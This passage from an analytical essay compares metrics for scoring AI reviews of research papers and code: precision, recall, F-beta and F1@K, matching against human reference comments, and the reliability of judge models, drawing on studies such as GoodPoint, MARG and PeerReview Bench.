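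Obvious points are useful to an author who has missed them, but other people are likely to mention them anyway. *Core* (2024) suggests that a model could similarly get high precision scores for factual writing by stating obvious facts or repeating the safest one. In code review, the obvious points are often about style. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) criticizes AI reviewers for making too many comments on style and best practice and too few on correctness and security. Its benchmark removes minor complaints from the human reference set so that a tool gains nothing by repeating them.

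When a problem is serious, withholding a correct but unusual comment about it is the most harmful of the four, because the author is unlikely to hear about the problem from anyone else.

### When one more comment raises the score

Let *TP* (true positives) be the number of matches, *k* the number of comments the model made and *G* the number in the reference set. If matching is one-to-one, precision is *TP* ÷ *k*, recall is *TP* ÷ *G*, and F1 simplifies to 2*TP* ÷ (*k* + *G*).

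Suppose the model could add one more comment, which has a probability *p* of matching a reference comment that the review has not yet covered. The comment adds 1 to *k* and, on average, *p* to *TP*. Precision rises if:

- (*TP* + *p*) ÷ (*k* + 1) > *TP* ÷ *k*, which simplifies to *p* > *TP* ÷ *k*

The new comment must therefore be more likely to match than the model's average comment so far. F1 rises if:

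- 2(*TP* + *p*) ÷ (*k* + *G* + 1) > 2*TP* ÷ (*k* + *G*), which simplifies to *p* > *TP* ÷ (*k* + *G*)

The right-hand side is half the current F1. This threshold is always lower than the one for precision, because the same number of matches is divided by *k* + *G* instead of *k*. Recall has no threshold, since any chance of a new match raises it on average.

Suppose a model makes five comments, each with a 13% chance of matching one of six reference comments. The expected number of matches is 0.65, which gives a precision of 0.13 and an F1 of 1.3/11 = 0.118. Adding a sixth comment with a 10% chance of matching would lower precision to 0.75/6 = 0.125 but raise F1 to 1.5/12 = 0.125.

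In the GoodPoint test, GPT-5.2's precision and F1 were both 0.13. Adding a comment with a chance of matching between 6.5% (half the F1 score) and 13% would therefore raise its F1 but lower its precision. Many comments probably fall in that range, since the average is 13%. These figures are approximate because GoodPoint uses many-to-many counting.

Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of reporting a data leak. A comment about the leak then has only a 10.4% chance of matching the consensus, even if there is no doubt that the leak is real. A model should leave the comment out to get high precision, but include it to get a high F1. If each reviewer had only a 10% chance of reporting the leak, the comment's chance of matching would be 2.8%, too low to include it for either goal.

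Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a program that labels items as positive or negative gets its highest F1 by labeling as positive every item whose probability of being positive is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve. This threshold never exceeds 0.5, and it depends on the other items in the batch. An item with a probability of 0.1 is worth labeling as positive if it is the likeliest one in its batch, but not in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, because the threshold there is about 1/3. In reviews, the same comment can therefore raise F1 on a paper where little else matches and lower it on a paper with many matches.

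F1 has a different weakness: it can reward padding. Lipton and colleagues also proved that a program with no information about which items are positive gets its highest F1 by including all of them. If each of a reviewer's comments has a 13% chance of making a new match, writing twenty instead of five raises its F1 against six reference comments from 0.118 to 0.20, while its precision stays at 0.13. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same bar of half the F1, and a bar of half the precision for a measure proportional to precision times recall.

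### Five comments at random

To control for length, Mun and colleagues scored five random comments from each review.

Keeping a random subset of a model's comments leaves expected precision unchanged. If 3 of 20 comments match, five chosen at random contain 0.75 matches on average, so expected precision is still 0.15. Recall falls, however, because some of the discarded comments may have matched points that the remaining five do not.

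For GPT-5.2, the sample contained about a quarter of the average review (5 of 20.72 comments). A reference comment that matched exactly one of GPT-5.2's comments had about a 24% chance of having that match in the sample, and one that matched several had a higher chance of having at least one there. The recall of the full review can therefore be at most about 0.165 × 20.72 ÷ 5 = 0.68. This bound is approximate because review length varies between papers. The true figure could be far lower. For example, it would be a little under 0.4 if each reference comment that GPT-5.2 covered had matched two of its comments.

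By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Flash, which averages 10.79 comments per review, has a recall of at most 0.36 for its full reviews. Its recall was slightly higher than GPT-5.2's in the sampled test, but GPT-5.2's full reviews may cover much more.

GoodPoint-SFT often wrote fewer than five comments, so it had fewer chances to match. If it had written at least five for every paper, and the extra comments had matched as often as the others, its recall would have risen from 0.112 to roughly 0.14, still below GPT-5.2's 0.165.

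Sampling also makes the precision comparison uneven. For many papers, the evaluator scored all of GoodPoint-SFT's comments but only a random quarter of GPT-5.2's, including some from the end of a long list. If someone had asked GPT-5.2 for its five most important comments, those would probably have matched more often than its average comment. They would need to match only about 6% more often to erase GoodPoint-SFT's lead in precision.

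### The model's own top comments

Another way to control for length is to score each model's first *k* comments, or the *k* it marks as most serious. Precision at *k* is the share of those comments that match. This gives a model credit for good ordering, and it may be closer to how people read. Jin (2026) argues in *What Makes a Good AI Review?* that researchers sorting through a review usually start with the top few concerns, but does not test this.

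Jin compared AI reviews of 48 machine-learning papers with the official record, including the decision by the area chair, who weighs the reviews and accepts or rejects each paper. For the 24 rejected papers, Jin counted how many of the problems that led to the rejection appeared among each AI system's *k* most severe comments. The systems included MARG and the single prompt from Liang and colleagues' 2023 study, which Jin ran on two models.

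| Share of decisive problems found | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' prompt, Claude Opus | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Liang and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Claude Opus made about ten comments per rejected paper and found 68% of the decisive problems, so five comments chosen at random would have found about a third of them. Its five most severe comments found 48%, a difference that random sampling would have hidden. But for this prompt, a separate labelling step assigned the severity levels, so the result partly reflects those labels and not only the model's output.

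Reporting a curve over several values of *k* is safer than reporting a single value, because the choice of *k* can change how the systems rank. On GPT-4o, the single prompt is ahead of MARG for the top three comments but slightly behind for the top fifteen.

A curve can also reveal padding. On accepted papers, MARG presented only 10% of its comments as grounds for rejection, the lowest rate of any system. Jin assumes that accepted papers have no grounds for rejection, so a lower rate is better. But among MARG's three most severe comments, the rate was 28%. Jin calls this "concern dilution" because a system can make so many mild comments that its exaggerated ones become a small share of the total. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a similar effect in factual writing. When an answer gets the key fact wrong, its precision starts low and rises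 as the text adds correct but less important facts.

Any fixed *k* has drawbacks. With *k* = 5, for example, a model that rightly makes only two comments on a strong paper can't supply five, and one that finds twelve serious problems gets no credit for the last seven. Longer reviews can be better. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five comments to fifteen, its recall went up, and so did the share of its comments that their judge model approved.

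### The long reviews that users preferred

*MARG* gives an early example of a system that scored poorly on precision but did well with users. In the system, MARG-S, three groups of GPT-4 agents looked separately for problems with a paper's experiments, clarity and impact, and another group revised or removed each draft comment. The researchers compared MARG-S with simpler ways of using GPT-4, including the prompt from Liang and colleagues.

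The automated test compared each AI review with one human review at a time, so its scores do not measure agreement with a consensus. In a separate study, nine researchers submitted papers and rated every comment from three of the systems as good, neutral or bad, without knowing which system wrote it.

| Reviewer | Comments | Precision | Recall | Good comments per paper, according to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
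| Liang and colleagues' prompt | 4.0 | 9.96% | 9.67% | 0.3 |
| One-line prompt | 19.7 | 1.40% | 7.43% | 1.7 |
| Longer, tuned prompt | 11.6 | 4.61% | 10.62% | – |
| MARG-S | 19.8 | 4.41% | 15.84% | **3.7** |
| Human reviewer | 4.7 | **12.00%** | 9.42% | – |

Liang and colleagues' prompt produced shorter reviews than MARG-S, with more than twice the precision and a higher F1 (9.8% versus 6.9%, calculated from the averages). But users found about twelve times as many good comments in MARG-S's reviews.

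The length of the reviews explains only part of this, because users also rated a larger share of MARG-S's comments as good (22%, compared with 8% for Liang and colleagues' prompt). The difference in these shares was not statistically significant, but the difference in the number of good comments was. Users also rated 71% of MARG-S's comments as specific to the paper, compared with 40% for the prompt. Among accurate comments, they preferred the specific ones, rating 57% of them as good compared with 19% of the rest.

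As a comparison of systems, these results are now mainly of historical interest. Jin ran MARG and the single prompt on GPT-4o, and the two methods found almost the same share of the official concerns on rejected papers (0.27 and 0.25, respectively). The single prompt found 0.44 when run on Claude Opus.

### Can readers ignore the bad comments?

The MARG researchers argue that recall matters more than precision because people can easily recognize and ignore bad comments. MARG-S averaged 8.1 bad comments per review, compared with 2.7 for Liang and colleagues' prompt, so their argument depends on how much a bad comment burdens the reader.

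Suppose a good comment adds 1 to a review's value to the reader and a bad one subtracts *c*. A MARG-S review is then worth 3.7 − 8.1*c*, and a shorter review from Liang and colleagues' prompt is worth 0.3 − 2.7*c*. The shorter review is worth reading only if *c* is below 0.11, and in that range the MARG-S review is worth more. The shorter review is worth more only when *c* exceeds 0.63, where both reviews have negative value. The ordering is the same if neutral comments also count against a review.

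This calculation supports the researchers, but it assumes that the eighth bad comment burdens the reader no more than the first. Six of the nine participants called the MARG-S reviews "way too long". The one-line prompt produced nearly as many comments, but only three participants thought its reviews were too long and four thought they were the right length, probably because each comment was shorter. Participants also had to rate every comment, so we can't tell from the study whether they would normally have stopped reading halfway.

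Evidence from deployed systems is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that users of a public version of OpenAIReview gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike and complained mostly about false positives and nitpicks. In the AAAI-26 survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not, though some said the reviews were too long. People seem willing to tolerate some bad comments if the rest are useful enough.

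*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. One possible reason is that programmers who get used to ignoring a tool's bad comments start to ignore its good ones too. Another is that the AI comments concerned smaller matters.

*CR-Bench* (2026) warns that developers may abandon a tool that produces too much noise. It proposes a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the number of bugs found plus other valid suggestions by the number of wrong, irrelevant or insignificant comments. If good comments in the MARG study count as signal and bad ones as noise, the ratio is 0.46 for MARG-S and 0.11 for Liang and colleagues' prompt.

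Shorter comments would not satisfy every developer. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most frequent problem was incomplete AI comments, which 54% of respondents encountered at least half the time. Of the respondents, 26% had told the AI to adjust the length, tone or format of its comments, and 11% had scaled back AI review after negative feedback.

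The MARG researchers' argument is therefore more convincing for an author who has weeks to revise one paper than for a programmer who gets new comments with every change.

### Giving recall more weight

If missed problems cost more than bad comments, the evaluator can replace F1 with F-beta, which has a setting, β, for the importance of recall relative to precision:

- F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

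With β = 1, F-beta is ordinary F1. F2 treats recall as twice as important as precision, and F0.5 as half as important. Under one-to-one matching, the formula becomes (1 + β²)*TP* ÷ (*k* + β²*G*). By the same steps as before, one more comment raises the score if *p* > *TP* ÷ (*k* + β²*G*). *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves more generally that a single probability cut-off can achieve the best F-beta.

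For the reviewer with five comments, six reference comments and 0.65 expected matches, the bar for a sixth comment is:

| Measure | Chance of matching that the sixth comment must exceed |
|---|---|
| Precision | 13% |
| F0.5 | 10% |
| F1 | 5.9% |
| F2 | 2.2% |
| Recall | 0% |

With F2, the comment about the data leak, which had a 10.4% chance of matching, would be well worth making. Even a comment about the leak that each reviewer had only a 10% chance of reporting would be just worth making, with a 2.8% chance of matching.

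Changing β can also reverse a ranking. In the MARG results, Liang and colleagues' prompt leads on F1, but MARG-S leads on F2, by 10.4% to 9.7%. The order changes at a β of about 1.8. The evaluator should therefore choose β before seeing the results, based on how much a missed problem or a bad comment would harm the intended readers.

No value of β would make the scores fully match the users' ratings, though. The one-line prompt had lower precision and recall than Liang and colleagues' prompt, so it scores lower at every β, yet users found 1.7 good comments per paper in its reviews and only 0.3 in the other prompt's. Changing β shifts the weight between precision and recall, but F-beta still gives no credit for a good comment that is missing from the reference set.

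### Setting a target for the number of good comments

F1@K avoids the need for a complete reference set. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for long factual answers, where nobody can list every fact that a good answer might include. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use it in this form:

- Precision = supported facts ÷ all the facts in the answer
- Recall at K = supported facts ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
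- F1@K = the harmonic mean of the two

In F1@K, K is the number of supported facts that an answer needs for full recall. For reviews, an evaluator could count correct comments instead. With K = 5, Model A's two comments, both correct, give it a precision of 1, a recall of 0.4 and an F1@K of 0.57. Seven of Model B's eight comments are correct, so its precision is lower, at 0.875, but its recall is 1 and its F1@K is higher, at 0.93.

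The incentive to add comments changes once a review reaches the target of K correct ones. Before that, F1@K equals 2*S* ÷ (*k* + K), where *S* is the number of correct comments. This is the F1 formula with K in place of *G*, so another comment raises the score if its chance of being correct exceeds half the current score. After the review reaches the target, recall can't rise, and another comment helps only if it is more likely to be correct than the average one so far, which gives the model a reason to stop unless it is confident.

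K therefore acts as a target length, and a poor choice can penalize good reviewers. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of facts in the answers of all the models they tested. In the GoodPoint test, the median of the six models' average review lengths is about 11 comments. The average human reviewer in that test made 5.66 comments, so with K set to 11, their recall would be only about 0.5 even if every comment were correct. Adding another model that writes long reviews could raise K and lower the human's score further.

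F1@K also counts every correct comment equally, so a model that made five correct but trivial comments would score 1 with K = 5. Song and colleagues note that claims with overlapping meanings can distort the score too, so an evaluator would have to merge duplicate comments first.

Weighting comments by importance could prevent a model from scoring well by raising trivial points. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights facts this way when measuring the recall of factual answers against a reference set drawn from retrieved documents. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) tried the same idea on AI reviews of 20 computer-architecture papers, giving severe human comments more weight in recall. Across the 20 reviews, weighted and unweighted recall had a correlation of 0.99, so the weights barely changed which reviews scored well. The weights also applied only to problems that a human had raised.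 The AI made 4 to 54 other comments per paper, and all of them counted as false alarms, however serious the problem.

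## Valid comments that no human reviewer made

Model B had a precision of only 0.25 against the consensus of the three invented reviewers, even though seven of its eight comments were correct. Two of those seven (the small dataset and the data leak) each matched a comment from only one reviewer, and three matched no reviewer's comment.

A reviewer who doesn't mention a problem may have missed it or run out of time, so the omission is not a judgment that the problem is absent. An AI comment that matches none of the reviewers' comments can therefore be a mistake, a triviality or the most useful comment in the review.

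### Splitting validity into two parts

The share of a model's comments that are correct is its validity rate. It is an average over the matched and the unmatched comments:

- Validity rate = matched share × validity of matched comments + unmatched share × validity of unmatched comments

For Model B, this is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5/6 = 0.875. Its consensus precision is the matched share, 0.25. If every matched comment is correct and nothing is known about the rest, B's validity rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. For GPT-5.2 in the GoodPoint test, the range would be 0.13 to 1.

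The same identity can be rearranged:

- Validity rate = validity of unmatched comments + matched share × (validity of matched comments − validity of unmatched comments)

Matching ranks two systems correctly, however incomplete the reference set is, if matched comments are valid more often than unmatched ones and the validity rate within each group is the same for both systems. The system with the higher match rate then also has the higher overall validity rate.

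Precision can also rank two systems correctly if the better one is better at everything. In the GoodPoint project, Gemini 3 Flash had higher precision than the original Qwen3-8B (0.128 to 0.069), and paper authors judged more of its comments valid (72.3% to 41.5%). If all matched comments were valid and the precision figures carried over to those authors' papers, about 68% of Gemini's unmatched comments would be valid, compared with 37% of Qwen's. Most of the difference in validity would then be among comments that precision counts as errors.

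The ranking fails when a system is good at finding what human reviewers rarely look for. Suppose one system reads only a paper's text, and another also opens the authors' code and finds bugs there:

| System | Matched share | Validity of matched comments | Validity of unmatched comments | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the text | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Also reads the code | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | **0.82** |

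The second system is right more often, but its precision against the human consensus is less than half the first system's. Its best comments are about the code, which few reviewers open, so there are no human comments for them to match.

### Search engines and unjudged documents

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced this problem long before anyone scored AI reviews. They need to know which documents are relevant to a query, but there are too many to read. A typical collection from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations, has about 800,000 documents. For each query, assessors judge a pool of 1,000 to 2,000 documents taken from the results of several dozen system runs. Standard measures count every unjudged document as irrelevant.

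Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called bpref that ignores unjudged documents. For a query with *R* relevant documents, each relevant document that the system returns gets a score:

- Score = 1 − (judged irrelevant documents ranked above it ÷ *R*)

Only the first *R* documents judged irrelevant count, and bpref is the total score divided by *R*. Suppose a query has two relevant documents, and a system returns one of them, then three unjudged documents, then one judged irrelevant, then the other relevant one. The relevant documents score 1 and 0.5, so bpref is 0.75. The three unjudged documents have no effect, whereas ordinary precision would count them as errors.

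Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by deleting judgments at random and checking whether the ranking of systems changed. On the noisiest of three collections, the bpref ranking stayed essentially the same until half the judgments were gone, and on another until three quarters were gone. Scores on the standard measures fell steadily, and their rankings generally changed sooner.

Those deletions were random, so they put no system at a particular disadvantage. But human reviewers miss hard flaws more often than easy ones, so a system that specializes in hard flaws loses the most credit. Buckley and Voorhees had a similar concern about their own measure and wrote that more research was needed before anyone could trust it to evaluate novel systems that had not contributed to the pool. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007) studied judgments that are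 "highly biased against some systems" and tried to correct the bias by automatically building a fairer set from those judgments.

An exact equivalent of bpref for reviews would need comments that someone had examined and rejected. Peer review produces some of these when authors reply that a criticism is mistaken. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used such replies to clean the reference comments for 3,900 machine-learning papers. When an author disputed a comment, a language model used the meta-review (the summary by the person overseeing the reviews) to judge who was right, and the researchers dropped the comment if the judgment favoured the author. This step is unreliable. Human annotators confirmed 66.8% of the judgments overall and only 50.0% of those on rejected papers, where the meta-review tends to be negative about everything.

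Deng and colleagues sorted comments into 23 categories, such as experiments, comparisons and writing. On average, a single reviewer covered 5.1 categories and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2. AI comments in categories that no human reviewer had covered got systematically lower scores, so the benchmark skips those categories.

Skipping a category removes a penalty only when no human commented on that category at all. If one of Model B's new points were about statistics and no human had discussed statistics, B would no longer lose credit for it. If the point were about the experiments, where R1 had asked for a baseline, the evaluator would still compare it with that request and find little agreement. Comments in a skipped category also don't affect B's score, whether they are correct or wrong.

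### Scientists rate 2,960 comments

The direct way to learn whether unmatched comments are correct is to ask experts. In the *Nature*-family study, Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 human and AI comments on the 82 papers. The scientists worked on papers in their own subfields and answered up to three questions about each comment:

- Is the main point correct and clearly stated?
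- If so, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant?
- If it is at least marginally significant, does it come with enough evidence or reasoning?

The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open a paper's figures, supplementary files and code, run programs, and search the web except for sites that might hold the published reviews. They were prompted to write at most five comments, all on significant issues.

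The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of comments that were correct, fully significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | All three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | **92.3%** | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
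| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | **1.61** | **97.1%** | **60.0%** |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the top-rated human, but their correct comments were more often significant. GPT-5.2 scored higher than that human on the combined measure by a statistically significant margin, while the other two models were about level. The five-comment limit probably helped the AI reviewers, since human reviewers also listed typos and style issues, which lowered their averages. The scientists could also recognize the AI comments, which had a fixed layout with quotations from the paper.

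About 26% of the AI comments had no match in any human review of the paper. The scientists' ratings of the two groups were close:

| AI comments | Matched by a human | Not matched |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.4% | 81.8% |
| Fully significant, if correct | 63.5% | 57.6% |
| Enough evidence, if correct and at least marginally significant | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| All three criteria | 54.8% | 48.1% |

The differences in correctness and evidence could easily be due to chance, but those in significance and on the combined measure are too large for that. Substituting the correctness figures into the identity gives a validity rate of 0.74 × 84.4% + 0.26 × 81.8% = 83.7%, which agrees with the individual models' rates in the first table. An evaluator who counted every unmatched comment as wrong would have estimated the validity rate at 62% at most.

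The share of a system's comments that match human ones barely predicts how many are correct, because matched comments are correct only 2.6 percentage points more often than unmatched ones. Suppose 90% of one system's comments match and 50% of another's do. If both had the validity rates in the table, the first system would be correct only one percentage point more often. The second would overtake it if 84% of its unmatched comments were correct instead of 81.8%.

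The true difference may be somewhat larger, because the judge model's matching errors put some comments in the wrong group, which makes the two groups look more alike. The 81.8% figure comes from strong models choosing their five best points, and it would probably be lower for a weak model or a long list.

Matching carries some information about importance. One AI reviewer covered 26.9% of all human comments but 36.3% of those that met all three criteria. This is better evidence that the AI prioritizes well than Liang and colleagues had, because it uses experts' ratings instead of the number of reviewers who raised a point. But a well-supported comment on a central problem may also be easier to think of, which could explain the higher coverage.

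### How far the scientists agreed

A second scientist independently rated 908 of the comments, from 27 papers. The two agreed on correctness for 85.8% of the comments, on significance for 59.9% and on evidence for 88.0%. Cohen's kappa was low on all three (0.28, 0.31 and 0.12) because most comments got the same label, as in GoodPoint. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which also measures agreement beyond chance but is less affected by lopsided labels. It gives 0.82, 0.44 and 0.86.

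The high agreement on correctness comes mostly from comments that both scientists accepted. Both called 36 comments incorrect, and they disagreed on another 129. When at least one scientist rejected a comment, the other also rejected it only 22% of the time. This may be partly because raters were instructed to choose "Not Correct" if they had any slight doubt, including about clarity. Agreement on correctness was higher for AI comments (kappa 0.47) than for human ones (0.12).

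A validity rate of 82% therefore does not show that the other 18% of comments were wrong, because another scientist would have accepted many of them and rejected others. The average may still be stable enough to compare large groups, but the label on a single comment is weak evidence.

### What the AI reviewers got wrong, and what only they found

Kim and colleagues also collected 260 of the scientists' free-text remarks about weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint, made in 54 remarks, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for including too little detail to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but replied that CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to release them. In another 46 remarks, the scientists objected to demands as too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper.

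In 37 cases, an AI reviewer said the paper lacked something it contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had failed to correct a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction, with an equation, in lines 489 to 496. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models losing details when they summarize what they have read, which they do when the text, supplements and code exceed what they can hold at once.

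No careful human reviewer would make that comment about the air pollution study, so a match score would rightly give it no credit. But the score would also give no credit for discoveries in the code, which 28 remarks praised the AI reviewers for making. In reviewing a paper that used neural networks to model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the algorithm and the released code, and found that a reader could not tell which version the authors had run. No other reviewer, human or AI, checked this. The expert was impressed, and admitted to not reading code regularly because it "would consume a substantial amount of time".

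Statistical rigour drew even more praise, with 45 remarks. These tasks take patience more than rare expertise, and busy reviewers skip them. A score based on matching those reviewers' comments will undervalue any system that does these tasks well.

### How a 3.4% match rate covers a quarter of a review

Kim and colleagues found that only 3.4% of pairs of comments from two different human reviewers match. Yet 25.8% of one reviewer's comments have a match somewhere in another's review. Both figures can be true because each comment gets several chances. If a comment has a probability *p* of matching any one comment in a review, and the review has *n* comments, then:

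- Probability of at least one match = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An average human review has 8.8 comments, so the probability is 1 − 0.966^8.8, or about 26%. The formula assumes the chances are independent, which is not strictly true, but the result is very close to the observed figure.

The formula also explains why so many AI comments matched a human comment. A human comment and an AI comment match in 5.1% of pairs, and three human reviews contain about 26 comments. An AI comment's chance of matching at least one of them is therefore 1 − 0.949^26 = 74%, the same share that Kim and colleagues report.

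The matched share therefore depends heavily on how many human comments there are to match. With the pair rate fixed at 5.1%, the formula gives:

| Human reviewers in the reference set | Comments in it | Share of AI comments that match |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8.8 | 37% |
| Two | 17.6 | 60% |
| Three | 26.4 | 75% |
| Five | 44 | 90% |

The AI's comments are the same in every row, but an evaluator with one human review per paper would call 63% of them unmatched, and an evaluator with five would call 10% unmatched. Equally good systems may therefore have a precision of 0.37 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another. To compare these scores, an evaluator would have to draw the same number of human comments for each paper, or at least report how many there were.

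The uncertainty in the pair rates carries over to all of these figures. The 95% confidence interval for the human rate of 3.4% runs from 0% to 7.7%, and at 7.7% the formula would give coverage of 51%.

Two different AI models agree far more often, matching in 20.9% of pairs. The formula predicts that 63% of an AI reviewer's comments would match another model's review of about four comments, but only 37% would match a human review twice as long. AI-written reviews in a "human" reference set can therefore raise AI systems' scores considerably.

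The same overlap limits how much an author gains from several AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues counted the comments on each paper that met all three criteria and that no one else on the panel had made. Panels of three humans produced 3.9 of these per paper. Panels of two humans and one AI reviewer produced the same number, with fewer comments overall. Panels of three AI reviewers produced only 1.8.

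### Judging precision by validity and recall by matching

Precision and recall can use different tests. For precision, an evaluator can check whether each of the model's comments is correct, so valid comments that no human reviewer made still get credit. The evaluator can then use matching only for recall, to find the human reviewers' points that the model missed.

In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early version, MetaCritique, for critiques of AI answers to questions. GPT-4 splits a critique into the smallest statements that make sense alone. Precision is the share of these statements that are factual, and recall is the share of a reference critique's statements that the critique covers. On human-written critiques, GPT-4 judged factuality correctly 89.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a human doing the same task.

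The task was easier than judging a research paper, because GPT-4 could first write a reference answer to the question. Without that step, GPT-4's accuracy on critiques by language models fell from 88.0% to 81.5%. GPT-4 also wrote the reference critiques. Human raters rated these highly, but MetaCritique's recall still measures how much a critique agrees with GPT-4.

Kim and colleagues applied the mixed design to peer review in PeerReview Bench, which covers 78 of their 82 papers. The reference set contains about ten human comments per paper, all of which the scientists had found correct, significant and well supported. Recall is the share of these comments that the AI reviewer also makes. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's comments that meet the same three criteria according to a judge model. The judge model is an agent with access to the paper's text, figures and code.

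When two reviewers make the same point, both versions stay in the reference set, as in GoodPoint. If experts approved all the human comments in the invented example, the set would hold six comments: two on the baseline, two on the notation, one on the dataset and one on the leak.

| What the author receives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's two comments | 2/2 | 4/6 | 0.80 |
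| Model B's eight comments | 6/8 | 6/6 | **0.86** |
| Model B without its two useful new points | 4/6 | 6/6 | 0.80 |

B now scores higher than A and loses points only for its wrong comment and its trivial one. Leaving out its two useful new comments would lower B's score, whereas under consensus scoring, leaving them out would have raised it. But these comments count only toward precision, so B's recall would be the same even if it made ten of them.

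The table below gives the results for some of the models and services that Kim and colleagues tested.

| AI reviewer | Comment limit | Comments made | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | **95.5%** | 42.3% | **58.6%** |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 4.4 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 4.6 | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% |
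| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5 | 4.2 | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | none | 11.1 | 59.8% | **45.4%** | 51.7% |
| OpenAIReview | none | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% | 47.9% |

With the higher limit, GPT-5.4 made about twice as many comments without losing precision, so its short reviews had left out valid points. It also stopped well before fifteen comments, so it was not padding. Under the lower limit, it had the highest precision of the twelve models in the main comparison but ranked below most of them on F1. Raising the limit alone gave it the best F1 score.

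(The published F1 scores equal the formula applied to average precision and average recall, unlike GoodPoint's, so the two sets are not directly comparable.)

### When the judge model shares the reviewer's errors

The weak point of this design is its use of one language model to judge whether another's comments are correct. Kim and colleagues tested three judge models on the 908 comments that two scientists had rated. The models' correctness ratings matched the first scientist's 81.5% to 87.9% of the time, close to the 85.8% agreement between the two scientists.

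Human and AI comments differ in a way that average does not show. Kim and colleagues examined the mistakes that one judge, GPT-5.4, made on comments where both scientists agreed. Ten of the 13 comments it wrongly accepted were AI-written, although AI comments made up only 37% of the sample. In one, Gemini claimed that a paper's method was mathematically impossible, citing a real problem with data that record only proportions. Both scientists rejected the comment because the method corrected for that problem. The judge seems to have accepted it because of its precise technical language.

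The judge also wrongly rejected 41 comments, 29 of them written by humans. One reviewer asked the authors to state their sample sizes "in a consistent manner". The judge dismissed the request because the paper usually gave the sample sizes, although the reviewer had asked for consistency.

Another experiment shows how much this matters. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to filter comments on 53 papers, keeping only those it thought met all three criteria. The published averages make it possible to work out how many good and bad comments got through, with the scientists' ratings as the standard:

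| Comments that the judge kept | By three humans | By three AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Of those that met all three criteria | 58% | 79% |
| Of those that did not | 36% | 67% |

A useful filter would keep most of the first group and few of the second. On AI comments, GPT-5.4 hardly separated the two.

This is a reason for caution about PeerReview Bench's precision scores, which are higher than the scientists' ratings of the same models. The scientists found that 60.0% of GPT-5.2's comments met all three criteria, but its precision on the benchmark is 88.9%. The figures are 53.1% and 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50.2% and 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models wrote new reviews for the benchmark, so part of the difference may be real. But if GPT-5.2's new comments were only as good as the ones the scientists rated, the judge must have approved at least 72% of the comments that failed one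 or more criteria.

The order of the three models is the same either way, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini grows from about 10 percentage points to 36. Some of the inflation probably comes from instructing the judge to count any criticism that would genuinely help the paper as significant. But a lenient standard alone would tend to raise all three scores, and Gemini's barely moved. Kim and colleagues urge particular caution about scores when the judge and the reviewer come from the same model family.

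Adding judges from other companies may not help much. On significance, the three judge models agreed with each other 85% to 89% of the time, but with the scientists only 54% to 65% of the time. A majority vote among judges that make the same mistakes would repeat most of those mistakes.

A better safeguard is to have experts rate a random sample of each system's comments and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Each system needs its own sample because the judge's error rate depends on who wrote the comment. With 200 comments, a validity rate near 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The scientists in the *Nature*-family study needed roughly seven minutes per rating, so 200 ratings would take about 24 hours of expert time for each system.

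## Whether rankings hold when the reference changes

Every reference described so far has gaps, and a system can score well because of them. One way to check for this is to score the same systems against a reference built differently and compare the rankings.

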